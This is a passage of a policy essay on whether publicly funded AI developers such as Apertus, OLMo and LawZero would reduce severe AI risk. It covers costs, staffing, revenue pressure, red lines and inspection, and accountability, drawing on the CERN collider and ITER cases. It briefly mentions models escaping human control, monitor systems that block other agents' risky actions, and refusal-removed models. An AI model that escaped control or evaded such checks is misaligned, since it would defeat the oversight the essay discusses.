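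Releasing open weights therefore rules out several precautions that a company can take. Anthropic could have cut off any of the organisations it let use Claude Mythos, or withdrawn the model altogether. A developer committed to open weights can only decide whether to release a model at all.

In exchange, outsiders can check the developer's work. They could measure how much Apertus memorised, look up what it was trained on, and test how it behaves with its refusals removed. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a model well behind the frontier, because it can add little harm and outsiders can learn a lot from it. The trade-off gets worse as the model becomes more capable. At some level of ability, a careful public developer would have to stop publishing weights, which would be especially hard for Apertus, a project named after the Latin word for "open".

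Developers can make open models safer without relying on refusals by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Models trained without texts on hazardous biology still have little knowledge of it after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, and their general abilities don't suffer. The Apertus group wrote that it couldn't rely on refusals and had to deal with the problem in the data. It already had the tools to filter trillions of tokens, but it used them for consent, privacy and offensive language, not for hazardous knowledge.

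### What the freedom has paid for

A developer can do very well at compliance and transparency while doing little to reduce severe risk. Compliance means following rules about data, privacy and copyright, and transparency means letting others see what the developer did. Reducing severe risk means making it less likely that a model helps to kill many people or escapes human control.

Apertus did very well at the first two. It left out usable training data because website owners had objected, and it published almost everything a company would treat as a trade secret. Its freedom from revenue pressure clearly made a difference, since either step would have hurt a company's business.

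It is harder to find ways in which freedom from revenue targets helped protect against severe risks. The poisoning experiment and the tests on abliterated models have some value. But the largest companies run more extensive tests for dangerous abilities than the Apertus team has, and neither report on Apertus describes the team delaying a release because of its findings. Hernández-Cano and colleagues said that nothing in their tests justified a delay, which is believable for a model of that size.

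Supporters of public AI can fairly answer that Apertus devoted few resources to severe risk because it posed little. The project also declined to race, a choice that matters a great deal in the race model. Both points are true, but neither shows what the group would do if its model were dangerous, which is the situation the fourth premise is about.

Ai2, the Seattle research institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is a second example. It publishes the data, code and weights of its OLMo models, mainly so that scientists can study how language models work. OLMo 2 resisted jailbreaks better than Apertus and was less prone to stereotypes, but both projects put openness first, and their safety work consists mostly of training the model to behave well.

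In 2025, two years after proposing a network of public laboratories, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit funded by donations. It aims to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could estimate how likely another AI's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Bengio doubts that companies will put enough effort into a system with so few commercial uses.

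Apertus, OLMo and LawZero all lack profit-seeking owners, but only LawZero focuses mainly on severe risk. Its founder created it for that purpose, while the Swiss universities wanted an open model in many languages and Ai2 wanted a model scientists could study. If developers like these generally pursue the goals they were created for, a government that wants a public developer to put safety first will have to write safety into its mission and budget, because having no shareholders won't be enough. LawZero's system is meant to check agents that other companies sell, so those companies would have to be willing to use it.

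## Whether a public developer would have the money, staff and influence to matter

Apertus's developers could ignore the market partly because the model was cheap to build. Developing models near the frontier would cost far more. The second premise requires public money to cover that cost so reliably that the developer never needs to sell anything. The fifth requires the developer's work to affect how other people build the most capable systems.

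### The sums on one scale

The Apertus team trained its first model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips over several months. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), puts the electricity for this phase alone at more than a million Swiss francs. Renting 4,096 chips for three months would cost $13 million to $27 million at the rates Denain and Wu assume. Scaling down the earlier estimate for 10^26 operations gives a similar range, $8 million to $38 million. Neither range includes salaries or experiments.

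The Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2024 that a laboratory able to compete with the leading companies would cost €31.5 billion over three years. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which hold two AI chips each. Networking, buildings and cooling would cost €11.5 billion, staff €4.5 billion, and energy and other running costs €2.5 billion. The Centre thinks a laboratory half the size would be worse value, because most customers choose the best model they can get and a slightly inferior one might earn almost nothing.

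In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for a project of similar size, though not a laboratory. According to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), companies would build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU and member states had committed only about €1 billion at that stage, and that the chips would still come from America.

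The budget also looks tight. The Centre's figures work out at about €61,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the network and buildings. At that price, 700,000 chips would cost €43 billion, so either hardware has become cheaper, the Commission is counting differently, or the plan needs more money.

At €1 to $1.14, the rate in July 2026, the sums compare like this:

| Who is spending, and on what | Sum | Period |
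|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version, final training run | $8–38 million | once |
| EU, AI supercomputers (announced 2024) | $0.9 billion | three years |
| EU gigafactories, public money committed by July 2026 | about $1 billion | once |
| EU gigafactories, full plan | $34 billion | once |
| The Centre's proposed laboratory | $36 billion | three years |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure | nearly $10 billion | one quarter of 2026 |
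| Microsoft, infrastructure | $80 billion | 2025 |

The Microsoft figure comes from the company's own January 2025 plan, which Petropoulos and colleagues quote. The companies' spending figures include the cost of serving customers, but the gap is still wide. The Centre's laboratory would spend about $12 billion a year, while Anthropic was spending almost that much every three months by the autumn of 2026.

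Rich governments could afford to match this. Schneier and Sanders note that the US Congress already manages a research portfolio of $200 billion. The Centre's laboratory would take about 6% of that, and one that spent at Anthropic's rate would take about a fifth. Europe would find it harder, since €10.5 billion a year is more than three quarters of what the EU spends on Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The Centre considers it unrealistic to move that much within the EU budget. It prefers joint borrowing, or money pooled from the EU, its members and companies, but both bring in people who expect something in return.

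### Where Apertus stands

The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model* reports that the first Apertus usually scored below open models of similar size from Meta and Alibaba on knowledge and reasoning. Apertus also usually scored below OLMo 2, which comes from a charity and has less than half as many parameters, so having no customers can't fully explain its lower scores. It beat Meta's model at translating between German and six varieties of Romansh, a language no company has much commercial reason to support.

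The gap with the best closed models was much wider. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Federico Magnolfi estimates that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at release. Magnolfi works at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus and has no obvious reason to disparage it. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, but Magnolfi's colleague Damiano Binaghi told Ibrahim that it still trails other open-weight models at tasks that take several steps, such as comparing and booking flights.

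Some of that weakness comes from choices that supporters of public AI would applaud, such as leaving out data from websites whose owners had opted out. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a truly open developer probably can't use some data, and that its model is less capable as a result.

Apertus has found users anyway. Ibrahim counted four million downloads by September 2026, at least 70 organisations running the model and more than a hundred adapted versions. By the end of October, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* put downloads at over six million. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because one person may download a model many times and never use it. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company, and the supercomputing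 centre CSCS (2026) reports that the Basel news site Bajour uses it to prepare local political news. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested the model for a city information service, hadn't yet used it in any client's project.

These users mostly want privacy, openness and good Swiss German. Providing these is a public service, and it suggests that a modest public developer can be useful even far behind the frontier. But this work has very little to do with the systems that worry safety researchers.

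### Whether better algorithms make the frontier affordable

The sums above may overstate the cost of competing at the frontier. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent improvement in models' capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the computing power used to train them. Some of the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

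A run of that size would take two to five years on the 4,096 chips that trained Apertus. The Centre's 400,000 chips could do it in 8 to 20 days on the same assumptions, and probably faster, since they are newer than the chip in Denain and Wu's calculation. A single rich country could buy a machine somewhere between these two sizes. Petropoulos and colleagues drew a similar lesson from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did surprisingly well in early 2025 with relatively little money, and argued that nobody should assume the richest developer will win.

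But discovering better algorithms takes experiments. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Kaplan, who makes the case for algorithms, still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. Companies also keep their best methods secret. A public laboratory can copy what others publish, but that brings it only to roughly where the leaders were some time ago. To go further, it has to pay for its own experiments or wait for others to publish more.

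So cheaper training lets a well-funded public laboratory build models as good as last year's best, but matching this year's best remains expensive. The leading developers benefit from better algorithms too, and they have more chips to use them on. Last year's level would be good enough for a national translation service and for many kinds of safety research, but not for taking the lead and then slowing down, as Brundage's merger plan requires.

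### Paying the staff

The Centre's budget allows for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, write on Schneier on Security that if the public is paying, salaries at the laboratories they would nationalise should be "aligned to the civil service", and that anyone who doesn't like it can leave.

This is a reasonable view of fairness, but acting on it would save surprisingly little money. Cutting average pay at the Centre's laboratory to €100,000 would save €3.6 billion over three years, or 11% of the budget. The laboratory would then risk having too few people who know how to use its €24.5 billion worth of equipment.

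Schneier and Sanders answer that their plan would take effect only if investors abandoned the companies, and by then few private employers might be left who could offer researchers more money. That could well be true of small firms, but it is less likely of Google or Meta, which could pay researchers out of their other businesses even if the market for AI models collapsed.

European public bodies have already had trouble hiring specialists. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, added only 21 people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36. It blamed a shortage of experts and its own small administrative team. Petropoulos and colleagues also blame restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC had chosen for itself, and they want any new laboratory to be free to pay competitive salaries.

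Money isn't the only thing that attracts researchers. The British and American AI safety institutes started by hiring a few well-known scientists, such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, and others followed them. Lower pay might even help safety a little, by putting off people who don't care about the mission. But Anthropic and its rivals also employ people who care about safety, pay them far more and let them work on the newest models. A public laboratory would have to offer something else, such as freedom to publish or a say in whether to release a model, and could do so only if its sponsors kept their promises.

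Apertus mostly avoids this problem because universities already employ researchers, and students value the experience. SATW lists training specialists as one of the project's main benefits, since few students get to work on a modern AI model. Some of them will presumably go on to work for AI companies.

### How revenue comes back

A public developer that runs short of money can always start selling things. The Centre's blueprint expects this from the beginning. On top of secure public money, Petropoulos and colleagues list three sources of income, and each would put a different kind of pressure on the laboratory:

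- **Licences for models.** Companies would pay to run the laboratory's models for their own customers. This income depends on having an attractive model ready, so it would bring back most of the pressure a company feels.
- **Spare computing power.** The laboratory would rent out chips it wasn't using. This income doesn't depend on releasing anything, so it gives the laboratory no reason to rush a model out. But nobody can use a rented chip for safety research, and in a lean year managers would be tempted to find that more chips were spare.
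- **Money for particular programmes.** A company would pay for research it was interested in and get part of the rights to the results. This affects which research gets done more than how fast it goes.

The Centre could face pressure to earn revenue after its three-year budget ends. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. Going by the Centre's own figures, replacing the GB200 units that often would cost about €3.3 billion a year, and staff, energy and upkeep would cost about another €2.3 billion. Governments could agree to pay only half of this, a cut that a finance minister could make in one budget without mentioning safety. The laboratory would then have to earn about €2.8 billion a year to maintain its capacity while its competitors grew.

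The Centre's 2024 report says that if the EU borrows the money, it needs a credible plan to repay it, so the laboratory has to be "designed to pay for itself". Member countries would hold shares and might receive dividends. In a shorter article, the Centre claims that the laboratory would escape many of the dangerous competitive dynamics among AI companies because its purpose would be to benefit society, not shareholders. The same article explains that the shareholder system can work only if the laboratory generates revenue. Public shareholders may be more patient than private ones, but a laboratory that has to pay dividends and repay loans isn't free of revenue pressure in the sense the second premise requires. The 2024 report also warns that some partner companies might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and leaves it to the managers to stop them.

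Apertus is in a much better position. It has commercial partners, but it doesn't seem to depend on them to survive. The project's website lists Swisscom, the Swiss telephone company, as a strategic partner of the Swiss AI Initiative. Since September 2026, users of Lumo, the Swiss company Proton's assistant, have been able to choose Apertus 1.5 and volunteer feedback, which Proton passes to the researchers. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says such feedback was the one thing open models had lacked, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

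The Proton arrangement might even make Apertus safer, since the project had few users to complain when the model went wrong. But it also gives a company an interest in the next version arriving on time and pleasing its customers. That pressure is mild today, because nobody's salary in Lausanne or Zurich depends on Lumo. It would be stronger if the project needed Proton's money to build a model ten times the size.

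The second premise is therefore most believable for projects that cost tens of millions, which a university or a small country can pay for out of ordinary research money. Even these projects compete for resources. Apertus already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing power, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that not everyone agrees with how that power is divided. At a scale of tens of billions, the Centre's laboratory and the EU's gigafactories would both rely partly on private money.

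### Influence from behind the frontier

In the race model, a laboratory two years behind the leaders does not push them to go faster or make them more careful. Such a developer could make the most capable systems safer only indirectly.

In Swisscom's launch announcement (2025), Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of Apertus, said the project aimed to provide a "blueprint" for trustworthy AI. Others have followed it, including AI Singapore and the EPFL researchers behind MeditronFO, an open framework for medical models, but these are public or academic projects much like Apertus itself. Methods have mostly passed from the big companies to Apertus, as in its training on the Swiss charter.

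An example can still influence companies through the law. If a company says it can't honor objections that website owners made after their pages were copied, a regulator can now point out that Apertus, a university project, did so and lost about 8% of its English text. The company could reply by pointing to Apertus's test scores. For a rule about consent, that is an argument about money, and legislators can decide that the loss is worth it. A rule about severe risk is harder to support with an example, because a precaution that works on a model with little dangerous knowledge may fail on one that has a lot.

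A public benchmark of good practice might do more, because customers and officials could compare every developer on the same scale. AIAL does a small version of this by grading summaries of training data. Its experience slightly weakens the case for public developers, though, because it gave one of the most open projects in the world a C for transparency, and did so without building a model. A government that wanted a benchmark could fund the grading without also funding a lab.

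Students who learned on Apertus to check the training data and publish the results probably also do some of this at companies, as far as their managers let them, but nobody has measured it. A few dozen graduates would have trouble changing the schedule of a company with investors to satisfy.

The Centre's better idea is to work on approaches that companies neglect. In a 2024 report, it advised Europe not to compete with American companies using their own methods, because they have more experience, better equipment and years of secret results. It proposed three to ten research programmes on less fashionable approaches, such as systems that researchers can prove will stay within set limits. Companies tend to copy one another, so a public laboratory could try designs that might fail. Britain's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into provably safe AI, about 0.2% of what the Centre's laboratory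 would cost, so a country can fund this kind of research without building the whole laboratory. But somebody would eventually have to show that the design works in a large model, and then persuade companies to use it even if it is less capable.

A public laboratory could also save most of the cost of training by starting with other people's models. Schneier and Sanders reckon that the best free models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind those of the leading companies. A team that spent its whole budget on testing one of these, finding out how it works and making it safer would be studying something much closer to the frontier than Apertus. The Centre agrees that if open models keep up with closed ones, a public laboratory has less reason to build its own from scratch. The team wouldn't know what data the model had been trained on, and the companies it depended on could stop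 publishing their weights or change the licence at any time. For safety research aimed at today's dangers, starting with an open model still looks like better value than building one that is two years behind.

### Red lines and inspectors instead of a laboratory

The campaigner who called a CERN for AI a distraction would give up on the laboratory altogether. The campaigner thinks AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research won't supply, and expects a catch-up laboratory to trail the leaders and the leaders to refuse a merger. A centre that only tests models would have no power to stop anyone, so companies would have no more reason to be careful.

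Governments should instead agree on binding red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and set up an agency to check that everyone complies. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors to see whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Companies that signed a set of commitments in Seoul have already made a start by promising to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for some kind of international oversight.

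The strongest point in this argument is that a rule applies to every developer in the race. A careful public laboratory can slow only itself, whereas a red line with inspectors slows the leader and its nearest rival together, so neither has to fear that the other will carry on. If Anthropic means it when it says it would pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same, it is directly asking for this kind of arrangement.

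Supporters of a public laboratory can reply that a treaty is no easier to get than a merger. It needs the signatures of the United States and China, which both want to win the AI race. A European laboratory needs no permission from outside Europe. The EU had EuroHPC running ten months after the first proposal, and few arms-control treaties have been concluded that quickly. Anyone who calls the merger unrealistic and the treaty realistic needs some evidence that governments are more willing than companies to accept limits, and a few speeches by chief executives aren't much evidence of that.

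The history of the IAEA doesn't quite fit the proposal either. The campaigner wants the agreement first and the agency second. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, both to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to guard against its misuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency most of its inspection work, opened for signature only in 1968. By then the agency had a staff who understood reactors. This history could support an argument for building technical expertise first, in a public laboratory or elsewhere, so that it is available when governments are ready to sign.

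Inspectors need expertise. They cannot enforce a red line such as "no model that can substantially help make a biological weapon" until someone has worked out how to test for it, and the people who know most about testing work for the companies that would have to comply. A public laboratory could train inspectors, develop the tests and try them on its own models. The need for this expertise weakens the claim that only enforcement is missing, and the campaigner admits that anyone who rejects that claim might reach a different conclusion.

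The Centre has already designed something similar. Its 2024 report describes a unit inside the laboratory that would collect incident reports, assess dangerous abilities in companies' models and alert the authorities. The unit would stay independent of regulators so that companies wouldn't be afraid to share information with it. It could therefore advise and warn but not stop a model, which is the weakness the campaigner objects to. A government that wanted red lines would still need a separate agency to enforce them.

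It also makes sense to keep the two apart because the Centre's laboratory would license its models to earn money, and companies would be unlikely to open their files to a competitor. An agency that both built and inspected models might also be lenient with its own, as the Atomic Energy Commission was with its Rocky Flats plant. A laboratory and an inspectorate are compatible if they have different bosses and the inspectorate can order a developer to stop.

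Public AI development and regulation compete for political attention more than for money. European governments are funding gigafactories to catch up with America and China, and they probably wouldn't spend the money on inspectors if they dropped the gigafactories. But a minister who has opened a national AI laboratory can claim to have done something about AI, which makes it easier to put off the harder job of limiting it. That is a fair reason to call the laboratory a distraction, at least when its sponsors present it as a safety measure.

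If governments did set up an inspectorate, a laboratory behind the frontier would matter much more. Suppose the laboratory's researchers found a way to keep knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a model and showed that the model lost nothing else. Governments could then require every large developer to use the method and check that each one had. Without an inspectorate, the researchers could only publish the method and hope that companies in a hurry would adopt it.

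## Who judges the risk and who answers for harm at a public developer

Critics think public developers are more dangerous than companies because it may be unclear who is responsible for them. An inspector who finds a fault at a company knows whom to contact, but a laboratory funded by twenty governments and staffed by several universities may have no obvious contact. A company that causes a disaster can expect lawsuits, and its managers can expect to lose their jobs, so even a greedy company has a reason to be careful. A public laboratory lacks that reason if nobody there has to answer for harm.

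### The problem of many hands

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, describes the problem of many hands, which arises when many people contribute to a decision in different ways and it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Punishing individuals is unfair to those who couldn't have prevented the result, while punishing only the organisation either treats everyone in it as equally guilty or excuses them all.

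Suppose an international laboratory publishes the weights of a model, a start-up adapts the model to look for security holes, and a criminal uses the start-up's tool to shut down a hospital. Everybody involved has an answer:

- **The member states** each cast one vote out of twenty, on the advice of experts.
- **The governing board** relied on test reports that described no serious danger.
- **The universities** ran the tests they had agreed to run, and left the decision to the board.
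- **The computing centre** supplied the chips and never examined the model.
- **The start-up** made small changes to a model that the laboratory had released as safe.

All five answers could be true. Thompson, a political theorist, still thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. Normally a person is responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Group votes seem not to meet the causal condition, because if 15 of the 20 states vote for the release, any one of them could have changed its vote without changing the result. Thompson asks whether each vote would have been necessary without the surplus votes. With only ten other votes in favour, it would have been, so all 15 states count as causes.

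He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, because everyone could use it and then nobody would be responsible. The Apertus team came close to making this excuse when it released version 1.5 partly because other open models gave worse health advice. Comparing a model with its alternatives is a fair way to estimate how much harm its release adds, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should answer for that harm.

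A director is still responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when testers are short of time.

Even so, the blame each person deserves may add up to much less than the harm. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance, whose only job is to watch for faults in how the organisation works and get them fixed. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame. The overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, which is difficult because the best information tends to come from friends inside it.

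### Immunity and the EU's definition of a provider

The law can make the problem worse. People can usually sue a government only where its own law allows it, and international organisations are even harder to sue. CERN, which straddles Switzerland and France, has immunity from legal process in both countries, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Chatham House counted CERN's legal status as an advantage because it keeps politicians from interfering, but that status can also prevent people harmed by the laboratory from suing it.

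National courts don't necessarily offer a remedy against a supranational body. Wolters Kluwer's *Sovereign Acts of a Supranational Entity (EPO)* reports that, in a 2010 case about the European Patent Office, Germany's Constitutional Court held that people could challenge such a body's acts before it only if the body's own system for protecting rights had generally and obviously failed.

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be a public authority, and the model can be free. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the consortium itself, and the Commission assesses each case separately.

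The definition applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a university might argue that it isn't covered. The Apertus developers published a training-data summary anyway.

The start-up in the example would probably not count as a provider. Under the Commission's rough test, someone who alters a model becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For the first Apertus, a third is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $3 million to $12 million at the rates Denain and Wu assume. Teaching a model to look for security holes, or removing its refusals, takes far less computing power.

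The original developer's duties are light if its model is open and not among the most capable. The developer needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but it doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or write guidance for firms that build on the model.

The heavier duties, such as assessing severe risks, guarding against theft and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, whether or not the model is open. The first Apertus used about two thirds of that. Version 1.5's extra training probably brought the total to around 8 × 10^24, so a few more rounds like it would pass the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is dangerous enough.

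The European Commission has been able to enforce all these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. But a fine doesn't compensate the hospital, and the Commission might have trouble collecting one from a provider with immunity like CERN's.

### How CERN judged its own collider

CERN has already had to judge whether one of its projects might destroy the world. Its Large Hadron Collider smashes subatomic particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth.

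No outside regulator had the job of judging that risk, so CERN asked five physicists to do it. John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann worked at CERN, and Igor Tkachev worked at an institute in Moscow. The group relied on a paper about black holes that Mangano had written with Steven Giddings, an American physicist. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory's governing council, then reviewed their report.

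The black-hole paper had three layers of argument:

1. Several physical theories predict that such a tiny black hole would evaporate at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth at such energies for billions of years. The Earth would have stopped any charged black holes they made, and it is still here.
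3. If a black hole could survive and also lose its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or it would have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, praised this layering, because each argument covers for a possible failure in the one before. But they objected to treating the report as the last word. A safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, and the argument might not be. The full chance is

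P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

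Such mistakes had already happened. An American collider, RHIC, started up in 2000 after physicists had argued that it wouldn't turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One of the papers used about 30 steps to estimate the risk at less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. RHIC had been running for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in the physicists' reasoning. The physicists had taken the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions were safe, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The estimated risk was still tiny after correcting for this.

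Johnson, a law professor, describes another RHIC paper, which put the risk below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the paper, its writers lowered the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped saying how much risk was acceptable.

Ord and colleagues then asked what people would have to believe to accept the new collider based on the report alone. With 6.5 billion people alive and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens has to stay below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low.

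Ord and colleagues chose the limit and the other figures only as an illustration, and a physicist could reasonably reply that a mistake in the paper wouldn't make a planet-destroying black hole at all likely. But that reply is a judgement about how much to trust physicists. Ord and colleagues wanted a wider group to make that judgement, with one team trying to assess the risk fairly and another trying to prove that a risk existed.

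Johnson objected to the position the reviewers were in. CERN had staked almost its whole programme on the collider, had spent billions, and was months from starting it. Reviewers with doubts would have had to tell their colleagues to stop, in a small profession that looked down on outsiders. Ellis told an audience at CERN that he wanted to give them "the ammunition" to reassure other people, and that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working. Johnson pointed out that a working collider would prove little, because a slow-growing black hole could sit inside the Earth unnoticed for years.

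The reviewers were very probably right, and Johnson didn't find an error in their physics. But they could use billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence, and an AI laboratory would have nothing similar. If its testers put the risk of a release at one in a million, but there was a 1% chance that they had missed a dangerous ability and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they had, the full risk would be about one in 10,000.

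People who distrusted the reviewers went to court:

- **Switzerland.** Johnson reports that a 2008 case failed because of CERN's immunity.
- **The European Court of Human Rights.** It refused to block the start-up, though it had yet to decide whether the collider violated the right to life, as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported at the time. Johnson says the refusal came in a brief email without reasons.
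- **The United States.** Two plaintiffs in Hawaii wanted the US government, which had helped to pay for the collider, to study its environmental effects. The judge wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but dismissed the case and suggested that politics was the place for it. An appeal court agreed in 2010 that the government didn't control the collider and that fear of speculative harm wasn't an injury, according to the Daily Maverick (2010).
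- **Germany.** A woman tried to make her government use its membership of CERN to stop the experiments. The Constitutional Court found in 2010 that she hadn't explained coherently how the disaster would happen, and noted that scientific opinion overwhelmingly saw no danger, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

No court heard expert witnesses question one another about the risk. Most of these decisions were sensible individually, since judges can't stop a laboratory whenever someone fears an accident. Together, they left CERN as the only body that had examined the question in depth. If the critics had been right, the Swiss court could have blamed the treaty, the American court could have blamed CERN, and each member state could have said it was only one of twenty members.

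### The regulator that stopped ITER

China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are jointly building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and most of them contribute by sending parts. The organisation running the project has legal immunities, but its founding agreement obliges it to follow French law on nuclear safety, and the French nuclear regulator, formerly called ASN, can stop the work.

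ASN had set a "hold point" in 2013. ITER couldn't begin the main assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine at the heart of the reactor, until the regulator agreed. ITER applied in February 2021. On 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused, for reasons that included these:

- Calculations of radiation levels didn't show that workers would be safe.
- ITER hadn't finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the structure that has to hold up the machine.
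- Its model of the building left out recent design changes, and also left out damage that had already appeared, such as the foundation slab lifting away from some of its earthquake supports.
- The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that contains the reaction, were the wrong shape at the edges, so the planned welding might not work.

ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, sent the letter to ITER's director-general. ASN didn't need the agreement of any of ITER's seven members, and the director-general couldn't reply that China or Japan was responsible.

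ITER played down the letter in public. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), the head of ITER's safety department, described it as a request for further clarifications and said the schedule hadn't changed. ASN had warned ITER against doing anything hard to reverse with the misshapen sections, but in May 2022 ITER lowered one into the assembly pit.

Inspectors then found cracks in the cooling pipes of the heat shields. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, concluded that there was "no other solution but to remove" the section, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, and ITER lifted it out in 2023. The regulator hadn't known about the cracks when it wrote the letter, and ITER might have found them before welding anyway. Still, the hold point ensured that nobody had welded faulty sections together, a step ITER itself considered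 irreversible.

The regulator still controls that step. ASN's successor, ASNR, reported that ITER planned to apply again in 2026. It also found that ITER hadn't finished reorganising how it manages safety and wasn't paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reports that by July 2026 ITER had placed six of the nine sections in the pit, almost six months ahead of its new schedule. Barabaschi (2025) lists regaining the regulator's trust among the project's successful reforms, which suggests that the halt changed how ITER behaved as well as delaying it.

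ITER therefore shows that a laboratory with seven members and a treaty can still be accountable. But it is an easier case than AI in some ways. A reactor stays in one place, the regulator has long experience of nuclear plants, and people generally accept that radiation is dangerous. ITER's members also agreed to French nuclear law before construction began, when there was no work to stop.

### Companies have many hands too

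Companies aren't much better at this, which weakens the objection. In April 2010 an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. BP was drilling the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton did the cement work. As Thompson recounts, the official inquiry found that all three made mistakes, many of which saved them time or money. When the rig exploded, the workers didn't know who was in charge.

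AI companies also depend on other companies for chips, data centres and training data, and sell models that customers build into their own products. A company that publishes weights can blame whoever altered them, just as a university can.

Public and private developers can differ in how well victims are compensated after an accident. The US government held BP responsible for cleaning up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and compensating victims, and BP had the assets to pay. A smaller company might not have had enough, because limited liability means that shareholders lose no more than they invested. If an AI company caused harm worth ten times its assets, victims would get at most a tenth of what it owed them. A group of rich governments could pay far more, but a laboratory they ran together might be immune from legal claims. A public developer that waived its immunity could offer victims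 better protection than most companies can.

### Making somebody answerable

A public AI laboratory could avoid much of the trouble over who judges risk and who answers for harm by having its director sign each release. The member states could still set the budget and the rules, but the director would decide whether a particular model met the rules and publish the reasons. The states could overrule the director only in writing. Holding the director responsible is fair only if the director knows the facts and can refuse to sign. The managers who could have stopped Challenger's launch never heard about the engineers' warnings, so requiring one of them to sign a form wouldn't have helped.

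A public developer also needs an outside body that can stop its work. CERN's reviewers understood the physics, but most of them worked for the laboratory. The judges were independent but couldn't assess the physics. ASN had both the knowledge and the independence. An AI regulator could set hold points before a very large training run and before the laboratory published the weights. The AI Act only requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, and the developer doesn't have to wait for permission.

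The Commission might also be the wrong body to give it. Before the oil spill, the agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to encourage it, and Thompson thinks this would have weakened its oversight even without the corruption that investigators found there. The Commission enforces the AI Act and is also helping to pay for Europe's gigafactories. If it paid for a European laboratory too, it would be inspecting a developer it funds.

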